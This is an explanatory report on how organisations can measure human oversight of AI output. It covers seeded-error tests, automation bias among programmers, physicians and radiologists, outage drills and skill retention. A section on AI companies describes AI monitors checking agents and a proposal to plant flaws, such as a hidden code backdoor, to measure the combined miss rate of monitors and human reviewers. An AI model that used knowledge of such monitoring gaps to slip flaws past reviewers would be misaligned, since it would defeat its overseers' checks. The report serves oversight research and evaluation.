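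Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when participants had fixed the defect, averaging 4.30 in the first round compared with 4.12 when they hadn't.

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. In 23 of these, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check.

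In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate how much each gym member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or carefully testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. An organisation will therefore learn little about how many errors its reviewers catch by counting the tests they run.

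Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the defect. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 when participants fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they found it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Finding the defect may partly explain both differences, since repairing code takes time and catching an error gives people good reason to think they checked thoroughly.

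The 39% is an average over six very different defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. A different set of defects could have produced a much higher or lower average. The tasks were also short, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The figure is therefore not an estimate of what professional developers miss. However, Dissanayake and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, Kaufman and colleagues' *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, as evidence that developers can struggle to tell correct AI output from incorrect while remaining confident.

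### Physicians and radiologists with wrong advice

The programming study had no tasks in which people worked without the agent, so it can't show whether they would have written better code alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) does allow a comparison with unaided work. In this experiment, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own. The language model behind the system made enough errors that the researchers didn't plant any.

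Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to work out separate results for correct and wrong AI answers:

| AI's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

When the AI was wrong, physicians ended up with the right answer 34% of the time. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18 percentage points compared with their own answers moments earlier. Chanda and colleagues also report a relative self-reliance of 65%, meaning that physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 cases. This figure is higher than 34% because it excludes 44 cases in which the physician and the AI were both wrong at first. Physicians didn't reach the right answer in any of those cases.

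The 18-point loss may be smaller than it would be in a clinic, because these physicians had to decide before they saw the AI's answer.

Other studies found that wrong AI advice made health professionals less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

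#### A randomised trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

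Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap in the accuracy of their first-choice diagnoses was larger, at 18.3 points.

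Because the comparison group also had AI, the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none. If the physicians would have scored 75% alone, the mixture of sound and wrong recommendations lowered their score by about two points. If they would have scored 65% alone, the same mixture raised it.

The average score also doesn't measure the share of errors caught. If it covers all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the groups differed by about 28 points on the other three. Some physicians in the flawed group may have scored badly on those cases because they accepted the error, while others may have noticed it and still not known the right diagnosis.

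The trial is good evidence that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

#### Mammograms and experience

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how experience affects people's response to wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions themselves. All were correct for the first ten mammograms, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly:

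| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows how often radiologists reached the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion. The difference between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from correct ones, though it is often described as the harm alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 45 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 15.

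Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. It was also wrong on 30% of the later mammograms, so radiologists who noticed had more reason to distrust it than they would usually have with a real product.

### What affects the share of errors people catch

Of the factors linked to catching errors, expertise in the work itself has the most consistent support. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to reach the right rating when the AI suggested a wrong one. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were also less confident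 in their own ratings, which may have made them more likely to accept the AI's suggestions.

Experience with AI tools did not have the same effect. Programmers who often used AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. If knowledge of the work helps people notice errors, people who lose unaided skill should eventually catch a smaller share of them. But these experiments compared people with different levels of skill and did not follow anyone who was losing a skill.

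Errors are harder to catch when a cited source seems to support them. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source that the AI cited supported its answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. Physicians who had started with the right answer and thought no source supported the AI's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

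The citations may not have caused this difference. A physician who already doubts her own answer may be more inclined to think the source supports the AI's, and the wrong answers that seemed supported may have concerned harder questions. Researchers could test this by attaching misleading citations to randomly chosen wrong answers. Removing citations altogether would probably make physicians less likely to accept correct advice, since they accepted it in 77% of cases when they thought a source supported it, compared with 34% otherwise.

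The insurer that plants errors in AI-drafted letters should include some that look well supported. For example, a letter could refuse a claim by citing a real policy clause that does not quite apply. Reviewers who catch every invented clause number might still miss this kind of error.

None of these experiments varied how accurate people believed the AI to be, or gave some participants its true error rate. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust by showing every radiologist ten correct suggestions, so their results can't show how much this mattered. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, but the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

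Evidence about time pressure and volume is weaker still. Before the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, and several said they checked less when in a hurry. At the software company where each reviewer's load roughly doubled, reviewers approved more changes without comment, but nobody knew how many errors those changes contained. The insurer could test the effect of volume directly by giving reviewers 20 letters on some randomly chosen days and 40 on the others, and planting equally difficult errors in both. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors on the busy days, hiring another reviewer may do more good than a training course.

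### Changes in detection with continued use

In the programming study, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checking equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising what their tests showed.

This is weak evidence about continued use at work. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks between the rounds, so anyone who had missed a defect found out. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work often don't find out about the errors they miss, and they have no particular reason to expect a trap in the next document.

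None of these experiments retested the same people's error detection after weeks or months of ordinary AI use, so the evidence that it declines is mostly indirect. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. Much of the research it cites concerns critical thinking, vigilance and shortcuts such as treating code as correct because it passes its tests. This research makes a decline plausible but does not show how large or how fast it is.

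Detection could also improve as reviewers learn which mistakes their AI tends to make. The airport screeners' rising scores on projected images are consistent with this, but screeners get feedback on every image. The fake-news experiment by Rani and colleagues does not settle the question, because it tested how well people judged news items rather than AI output.

An organisation can investigate this by giving the same stored AI drafts, with planted errors, to reviewers who have used the system for a year and to new users with similar experience of the work. Assigning the start dates at random would make the groups more comparable. As in the insurance example, each group would need to see about 160 planted errors for a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference. The organisation should compare false-alarm rates as well as hit rates.

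### Testing the human reviewers at AI companies

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems now use AI agents for much of their own research. Other AI systems, called monitors, check what the agents do, and people review a small part of it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a seeded-error test of this whole arrangement. Under controlled conditions, a company would plant flaws throughout its agents' activity, for example a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report

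miss rate = planted flaws that neither the monitors nor the people identify / all planted flaws

They want the US government to develop a reporting standard that includes this figure. Companies would disclose their results to the authorities, publish them in transparency reports, or both. Independent assessors would examine the results.

Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of real agent activity. Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They quote Anthropic as saying it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

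The proposed miss rate would show little about those reviewers unless it were broken down. Suppose a company plants 200 flaws, the monitors catch 190, and the reviewers catch none of the other ten. The miss rate is 5%, which looks good even though the reviewers caught nothing. If they had caught five of the ten, the rate would have been 2.5%. The company should therefore also publish how many planted flaws reached the reviewers and how many of those they caught.

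Collecting enough results could take months. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agent activity a week. If one in ten contained a planted flaw, reviewers would see five flawed records a week and would need about 32 weeks to see 160. Planting flaws in more records would be faster, but the prevalence effect would inflate the hit rate. Pistillo and colleagues also expect such tests to overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

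They also suggest a similar test for decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to deploy a model. Some proposals from AI agents would contain deliberate flaws, and the company would report the share of flawed proposals that staff overrode. The test would also need sound proposals, since someone who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Recording when real errors come to light

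Planted errors show how well reviewers catch mistakes that someone has chosen. An organisation can also look back at the AI's real mistakes and record when somebody found each one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this for AI companies under the name "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". The company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item it would record:

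- whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI assisted
- any defects and how severe they were
- whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before the work went into use, or later

It would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, separately for each level of severity and type of review.

The same records could help the insurer. Suppose its AI makes 80 errors a year in 8,000 letters. Reviewers catch 70% of them in the first year and 55% in the second. Complaints and appeals reveal half of the missed errors within six months, and nobody ever finds the rest.

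| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI made | 80 | 80 |
| Errors found in review | 56 | 44 |
| Errors found later | 12 | 18 |
| Errors never found | 12 | 18 |
| Known errors | 68 | 62 |
| Share of known errors found in review | 82% | 71% |

The insurer can't see the first and fourth rows. The AI is as faulty as before and the reviewers are catching less, but the insurer sees known errors fall from 68 to 62, which looks like an improvement in the AI. The share found in review falls, but it is too high in both years because the calculation leaves out the errors nobody found. The number found later rises by half, which is the clearest warning here.

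Recent letters will look better than older ones because their errors have had less time to surface. The insurer should count only errors found within a fixed period after each letter, such as six months. It should also note any change in how easily customers can complain, since a new online form could increase late discoveries even if review stays the same.

Comparisons between types of review can also be misleading. If the insurer sends its most complicated letters for a second review, those letters may still contain more errors than letters reviewed once, even if the second review works well. Choosing some letters at random for the second review would give a fair comparison.

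Chan and colleagues acknowledge that later checks may miss some defects and may catch human mistakes better than AI mistakes. People can also disagree about what counts as a defect in work as complicated as a scientific paper, and companies may mean different things by "human review". Much work is part human and part AI, so someone has to track who wrote what. Chan and colleagues consider this metric the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies.

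An organisation that can afford both to plant errors and to track real ones through complaints can use each method to check the other. If reviewers keep catching 70% of planted errors while complaints reveal more and more real ones, the planted errors may no longer resemble the mistakes the AI makes.

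## Performance when the AI system is unavailable

When an AI system goes down, people have to do the work themselves instead of reviewing its output. Outages of the large commercial systems are now common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) cites figures from Ookla, which analyses users' reports of faulty online services. Ookla counted the days on which a major AI app drew more than ten times its usual number of problem reports in the United States. Across four apps, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Anthropic's Claude. The counts are based on problem reports, so they don't show how long the outages lasted or how much work stopped.

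### What to measure

Fallback performance has several parts. A team can do well on some and badly on others, so an organisation should record each one:

- time to notice, from the moment the AI fails until someone realises it
- time to resume, from then until staff are finishing cases without the AI
- throughput, the number of cases they finish per day
- error rate, the share of those cases that are wrong
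- coverage, the share of task types the team can still do at all
- backlog, the number of extra cases waiting when the AI returns
- clearance time, how long the team then takes to get rid of the backlog

The last two follow from the others:

backlog = (cases arriving per day − cases finished per day) × days of outage

clearance time = backlog / (daily capacity with the AI back − cases arriving per day)

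Coverage should be reported separately because total output can hide a complete stop in one kind of work. During an outage, a benefits office might decide ordinary applications by hand at a good pace but be unable to process those written in languages that only the AI can translate.

### A three-day outage

Suppose a benefits office with 20 staff decided 120 applications a day before it had an AI system. With the AI it decides 200 a day, the same number that arrive. During a three-day outage it decides 90 a day.

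Those 90 decisions are 45% of the assisted output. This percentage measures the office's exposure to an outage, in which it loses more than half of its output. The 90 decisions are also 75% of the old baseline of 120, a drop that could come from lost skill at working by hand or from a smaller staff. If the office has cut its staff from 20 to 15 since adopting the AI, each person still decides six applications a day, and the whole drop comes from headcount. If all 20 people were still there, each would be deciding only 4.5 a day, and lost skill would be one possible explanation.

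Skill may have declined even if each person still makes six decisions a day. The 15 who stayed may have been the fastest of the original 20, or people may be working as fast as before but less accurately. If 5% of manual decisions were wrong before the AI was introduced and 12% are wrong now, each person makes 5.3 correct decisions a day, down from 5.7.

Exposure can also grow when the staff themselves don't change. If a better model lets the office handle 250 applications a day, the 90 decisions staff can still make manually become 36% of assisted output, so an outage does more damage.

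In the three-day outage, 110 applications a day go undecided, which leaves a backlog of 330. Once the AI is back, the office can decide up to 230 a day, 30 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 11 working days. If the office loses half a day of manual work at the start because nobody knows what to do, the backlog grows by 45, to 375, and takes 12.5 days to clear.

Applicants wait much less than 11 days. If the office always decides the oldest application first, nobody waits more than about 1.7 working days longer than usual. If fewer than 90 urgent applications arrive each day, the office can decide all of them on time by putting them first.

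The office can use the same arithmetic to plan staffing. Suppose it wants to clear the backlog from a three-day outage within five working days. With 30 decisions a day to spare, it can clear at most 150 applications in that time. To keep the backlog that small, it would have to decide 150 applications a day by hand during the outage. At six a day per person, that takes 25 people, which is more than it employed before the AI, because it now handles more applications. Overtime after an outage or a contract with a second AI supplier would probably be cheaper than keeping that many staff.

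### Degraded output that nobody announces

A complete outage is usually obvious within minutes. A drop in the AI's accuracy is harder to notice, for instance when its supplier changes the model or a database that feeds it stops updating. Throughput then looks normal, and how long people take to notice the problem matters more than anything else on the list.

Suppose the share of wrong recommendations from the benefits office's AI rises from 5% to 15%, and nobody notices for ten working days. The office processes 2,000 applications in that time, so the AI makes 200 more errors than usual. If staff catch half of these, the office sends out 100 extra wrong decisions and then has to find them among the 2,000. A complete outage would have made applicants wait, but none would have received a wrong decision because of faulty AI advice.

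The office can shorten the delay by running the same past applications, with known answers, through the AI every morning. Several new errors on applications it used to get right are a warning. To find out whether staff would notice on their own, the office can build a practice queue from stored output of a worse version of the AI and record how long it takes someone to report a problem. Unlike separate seeded errors, these faults share a cause, so staff have a pattern to notice.

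### Taking over after automation fails

Long before chatbots existed, researchers were studying what happens when automation stops. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues discuss "out-of-the-loop" problems in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, and credit the term to a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris. People who have been watching a system instead of doing the task are out of the loop, so they are slow or inaccurate when they have to take over.

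Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older kind of AI that follows rules written by people. After it failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. They thought this was most likely because people had received information passively instead of working through the problem, and found that the amount of control people kept made a difference. In a later experiment with 30 people, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) found that people recovered less well from a failure when the automation had taken over carrying out the task.

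Wickens and colleagues also describe a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and others. It combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation (the "DOA" in the later paper's title). More automation went with better performance while the system worked and worse performance when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated the correlation between performance and the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after a complete breakdown, which nine of the experiments measured. For automation that chose what to do rather than only analysing information, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure seems to come from only two experiments, so it is much less reliable than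 it looks.

These correlations show the direction of an effect but not how much performance an organisation would lose. Most participants were students doing a task they had just learnt, and they had to take over in the middle of it. The research is therefore mainly about losing track of a situation rather than losing a skill over months. It applies more directly to someone supervising a live process than to a benefits officer, who can read an application from the beginning.

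*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The operators ran test procedures by hand or with three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, they did no worse with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

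Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve was part of the plant, and that the computer support never failed. This is a strong objection where outages are concerned, because the operators never had to work without the help they were used to. The study also had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

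Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether the trade-off holds for experts in realistic work. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can be used in practice to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Whichever side is right, an organisation has good reason to measure its own fallback performance, because it could not have predicted from the meta-analysis how many cases a day it would handle in an outage.

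### What airline pilots retain

Airline pilots are useful to study because automation does much of their flying, but they must still be able to fly without it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience, in a flight simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers recorded significant departures from the assigned course, speed and altitude.

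The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. During arrival, they strayed from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot on, 11 of 48 when they steered by hand and followed prompts from a system called the flight director, and 7 of 48 when they had neither aid. These differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed the assigned speed on 14 of 64 occasions while flying by hand. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without either aid.

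The pilots did worse at keeping track of the flight. The researchers took away the computer that normally follows the planned route and had them navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Only one pilot got through all three phases of the flight without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Most could still operate the beacon equipment. The serious errors came from failing to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

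Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the warnings that tell pilots about faulty instruments. When a pilot's altimeter began to lag, all 16 said something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. The warning went off at least four times for half of the pilots. If an organisation recorded only how long people take to notice a failure, these pilots would have scored very well.

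The more often pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight, the more navigation errors they made (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their navigation skills unless they actively follow what the automation does. But the study had 16 pilots and didn't control who paid attention, so it may be that less conscientious pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

The study also can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because it had no earlier test and no comparison group that had flown without automation. Some errors may have come from returning to unfamiliar equipment at an airport most of the pilots had never used. The copilot was told not to offer advice, so a normal crew would probably have done better. Casner and colleagues describe more direct evidence of forgetting from a 1971 experiment, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly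 on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. They had retained their control of the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had declined significantly.

The rules for pilots that Casner and colleagues describe reflect this difference. A pilot who had not flown for almost two years could still fly alone when visual navigation was enough, but the limit was six months for flying on instruments, which requires more thinking. Other organisations could likewise schedule more frequent practice for work that involves diagnosis or keeping track of a long procedure.

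Casner and colleagues also doubt that steering by hand to follow the flight director's prompts keeps a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp. If this applies to office work, a benefits officer who edits the AI's drafts all year does not get the practice she needs to decide an application from a blank form. Practice also has to vary. Pilots who said they had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, possibly because airline training repeats a few familiar failures.

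### Italy's ChatGPT ban and other interruptions

On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned four weeks later. Because the ban affected the whole country, researchers could compare software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere who kept access.

Kreitmeir and Raschky did this first in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which found that Italian users of GitHub, a website where developers share code, released less software in the first two business days of the ban and then quickly recovered. Their later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared the days just before and just after the ban. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that this version used data from 36,000 users and found no overall change in productivity among experienced developers,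 but slightly slower work on simple tasks such as debugging.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed developers for longer, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It compared GitHub users in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in total, and measured productivity as the number of new projects, code updates and proposed changes. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the other two countries (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%).

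The fall was concentrated among novices, whom Bonabi and colleagues defined as the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Novices' productivity dropped by 15.2%, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky had instead found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues point out that the earlier study looked at only four days on either side of the start of the ban, which was too short for effects on a whole project to appear.

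That can't be the full explanation, because their weekly figures show a drop of 8% in the first week, which includes the days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The drop was 3% in the second week, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth, which doesn't fit an effect that built up over time. The two studies also defined inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's group included everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017, about half of their sample, so many of them had used it for years. The effect on novices therefore remains uncertain.

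Some developers may also have got around the ban by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Others may have switched to the chatbot that Microsoft had by then put into its Bing search engine, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that no rival general chatbot was available. Either workaround would make the measured drop smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether.

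The Italian results provide little evidence about lost skill, whatever their true size. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when the ban began, which is hardly long enough for experienced programmers to lose their skills. The 6.4% is better understood as the help developers stopped getting when they lost access to the tool.

Newer evidence on office workers is limited. In a small diary study, ten frequent users of language models tried to work without them for four days. They found gaps in how they did their tasks, but working without the models also led them back to professional values they cared about. The study didn't compare the quality of their work with and without AI. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examined Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. People who post about an outage were probably affected by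 it more than most, and their posts can't be used to measure how much work they got done.

### Why a short outage may show postponed work

When an AI system goes down for two hours, switching to another task is often sensible. A programmer can answer email and write her code in the afternoon. She then produces no code during the outage, although she may be able to write it by hand.

Suppose the benefits office normally decides 25 applications an hour and has a two-hour outage. It decides 10 applications in that time instead of 50. Over the next two days, it decides 36 more than usual. The share of the lost work that staff had only postponed is

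postponed share = extra output after the outage / output lost during it = 36/40 = 90%

The outage therefore reduced the office's output by four decisions, not 40. A manager who looked only at the two hours would also underestimate what staff can do by hand. Staff made ten decisions in that time, a rate of 40 a day, but they make 90 a day in a three-day outage, when they cannot wait for the system to return.

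A short outage can also make a team look more capable than it is. Staff may spend a two-hour outage finishing applications that the AI has already analysed, or choosing the easiest ones. By the second day of a longer outage, they have run out of both kinds.

The office can estimate the loss from each outage by comparing it with normal hours. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) used this approach to study how 21 full ChatGPT outages affected share trading by private investors, comparing trading in each stock during an outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The office could do the same with its decisions per hour, provided it also counts output over the following days to see how much of the lost work staff make up.

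In Italy, the ban lasted long enough to make postponement a less convincing explanation. If developers had only postponed their work and caught up in the four weeks after the ban, productivity in those weeks should have been about 6% above normal. It was 1% below normal, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% below to about 4.5% above. This is evidence against a full catch-up within a month, but a partial or slower one remains possible.

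### Choosing between drills, simulations and real outages

An organisation can measure how people perform in an outage without waiting for its supplier to fail. It can switch the AI off for a day, with or without warning, or have people work through past cases in a simulation.

| Test | Realism | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced drill | Staff can prepare, so they resume work sooner than in a real outage | A backlog, on a day the organisation can choose | Low if urgent cases stay outside the drill |
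| Unannounced drill | Close to a real outage, including the confusion at the start | A backlog, possibly at a bad time | Higher, and staff may feel tricked |
| Simulation with past cases | Good for individual decisions, poor for queues and pressure | Staff time and the work of building it | None for clients |
| Real outage | Complete | No cost of its own, since the outage happens anyway | Nobody can stop it early |

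An announced drill is the best place for most offices to start. It gives a fair estimate of throughput and error rate, and reveals practical problems such as a missing paper form or an expired password for the old system. After one or two of these, an unannounced drill can measure how long staff take to notice the outage and resume work. Simulation is the right choice when a mistake could injure someone, which is why Casner and colleagues used a simulator to give pilots false airspeed readings.

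Planned maintenance lets an organisation measure performance during an outage with little extra effort. A hospital that takes its electronic records offline for an upgrade has to work on paper for those hours anyway, so it can log delays and errors as it would in a drill. It should also count the time staff spend entering the paper records afterwards, because that work adds to the backlog.

### A drill with stopping rules

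The benefits office could run a one-day drill as follows:

1. For two ordinary weeks beforehand, record how many applications of each type arrive, how many the office decides, the error rate and the number of staff present.
2. Give one manager the authority and the means to switch the AI back on within minutes. Have a few colleagues continue to decide urgent applications with the AI.
3. Block the AI for everyone else. Block other chatbots too, unless staff would be allowed to use them in a real outage.
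4. Log when the AI goes off, when someone first reports it and when the first manual decision is finished. After that, count decisions every hour by type of application.
5. Have colleagues outside the drill check each decision before it goes out, using the AI if they wish, and record the errors they find.
6. When the day ends, restore the AI and track the backlog until it is gone.

The manager should end the drill early if any of the following happens:

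- A wrong decision that could seriously harm an applicant gets past the checkers.
- An urgent application waits more than two hours.
- The backlog passes 150, the most that the office can clear in five working days.
- At least four of the first 20 decisions checked are wrong.

The last rule distinguishes fairly well between a normal day and a bad one. It will stop the drill less than 2% of the time if the true error rate is 5%, and about 77% of the time if the rate is 25%. A drill that ends early is still a result, so the office should report it instead of leaving it out of the average.

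If staff make 90 decisions a day, the drill will leave a backlog of about 110, which will take nearly four working days to clear. The office can reduce the backlog by switching the AI off for a randomly chosen half of the staff and testing the other half another day. But people working without the AI might then ask colleagues for its answers, and the office won't learn how the whole team copes with a growing queue.

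One drill day also gives an imprecise estimate. If manual output typically varies by about 10 decisions from day to day, a result of 90 is compatible with a true average of about 70 to 110. Four drill days narrow that range to about 80 to 100. The office could spread them over a year and change the scenario each time. For example, the AI could return wrong answers in a simulation instead of giving none, or the drill could take place when the most experienced officer is on leave.

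Staff should know in advance that the office will hold drills and will use the results to plan cover and training, not to grade individuals. Immediately after an unannounced drill, managers should tell staff that it was a drill. Otherwise people may lose trust in the AI, as Bainbridge warned.

The office can keep the same log during real AI outages. If staff average 100 decisions a day in announced drills but make only 85 a day in a real outage of similar length, part of the gap may be because the warning let them prepare for the drills. The office should then plan for 85 decisions a day during an outage.

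## Reading the four measurements together

Each of the four measurements can change for several reasons. If an insurer's reviewers catch fewer planted errors than last year, they may have lost skill or be checking less carefully. Their unaided scores help distinguish the two, because people who have lost skill should also do worse without the AI.

| Results | Likeliest explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
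| Unaided skill is steady, but people catch fewer seeded errors | Less effort, or a stricter criterion for flagging | False-alarm rate, time spent per item and workload |
| Unaided skill and seed detection both fall | Lost skill | A retest after two weeks with pay for accuracy, and a comparison with people who did not use the AI |
| Unaided skill falls, but seed detection is steady | Checking takes less skill than doing the work, or the seeds are too easy | Harder seeds, including omissions |
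| Agreement with the AI rises, but people follow correct and wrong advice at the same rates as before | A better AI | The AI's accuracy on a random sample that experts have checked |
| Agreement rises and people follow more of the wrong advice | Over-reliance, or AI errors that are harder to spot | The same stored output, shown to long-term and new users |
| Individual skill is steady, but the team does badly in an outage | Too few staff, or poor procedures | Decisions per person and time to resume work |
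| Everything gets worse at once | Harder cases, staff turnover or overload, possibly with lost skill | The same people's results on the same types of case |

Unaided scores can stay level while detection of seeded errors falls, because people know when they are taking an unaided test and concentrate, whereas seeded errors appear during ordinary work. The false-alarm rate helps show whether people are paying less attention or requiring stronger evidence before they flag an error.

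Chance can easily produce the wrong pattern. Suppose the reviewers really have lost skill, and the unaided test and the seeded-error test each have a 60% chance of detecting the loss. If the two tests are independent, both will detect it only 36% of the time. In 48% of cases just one will, and the insurer will look for the wrong cause. The insurer should therefore call a result "steady" only if the confidence interval excludes any loss large enough to matter, and otherwise record it as unknown.

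### The readiness framework

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures for judging whether people are ready to work with an AI system. The measures fall into four groups, and most need only a log of each person's first decision, the AI's answer, the final decision and the right answer. The table applies one measure from each group to the invented assessor who handled 100 claims.

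| Group | Example | Assessor's result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Regret, the share of cases that ended wrong although the person or the AI was right at first | 11% |
| Reliance and interaction | Reliance slope, the share of correct advice followed minus the share of wrong advice followed | 93.75% − 80% = 13.75 points |
| Safety and harm | AI-harm, the share of cases in which a right first decision became wrong | 6% |
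| Learning and readiness | Change in the reliance slope between sessions | Unknown after one session |

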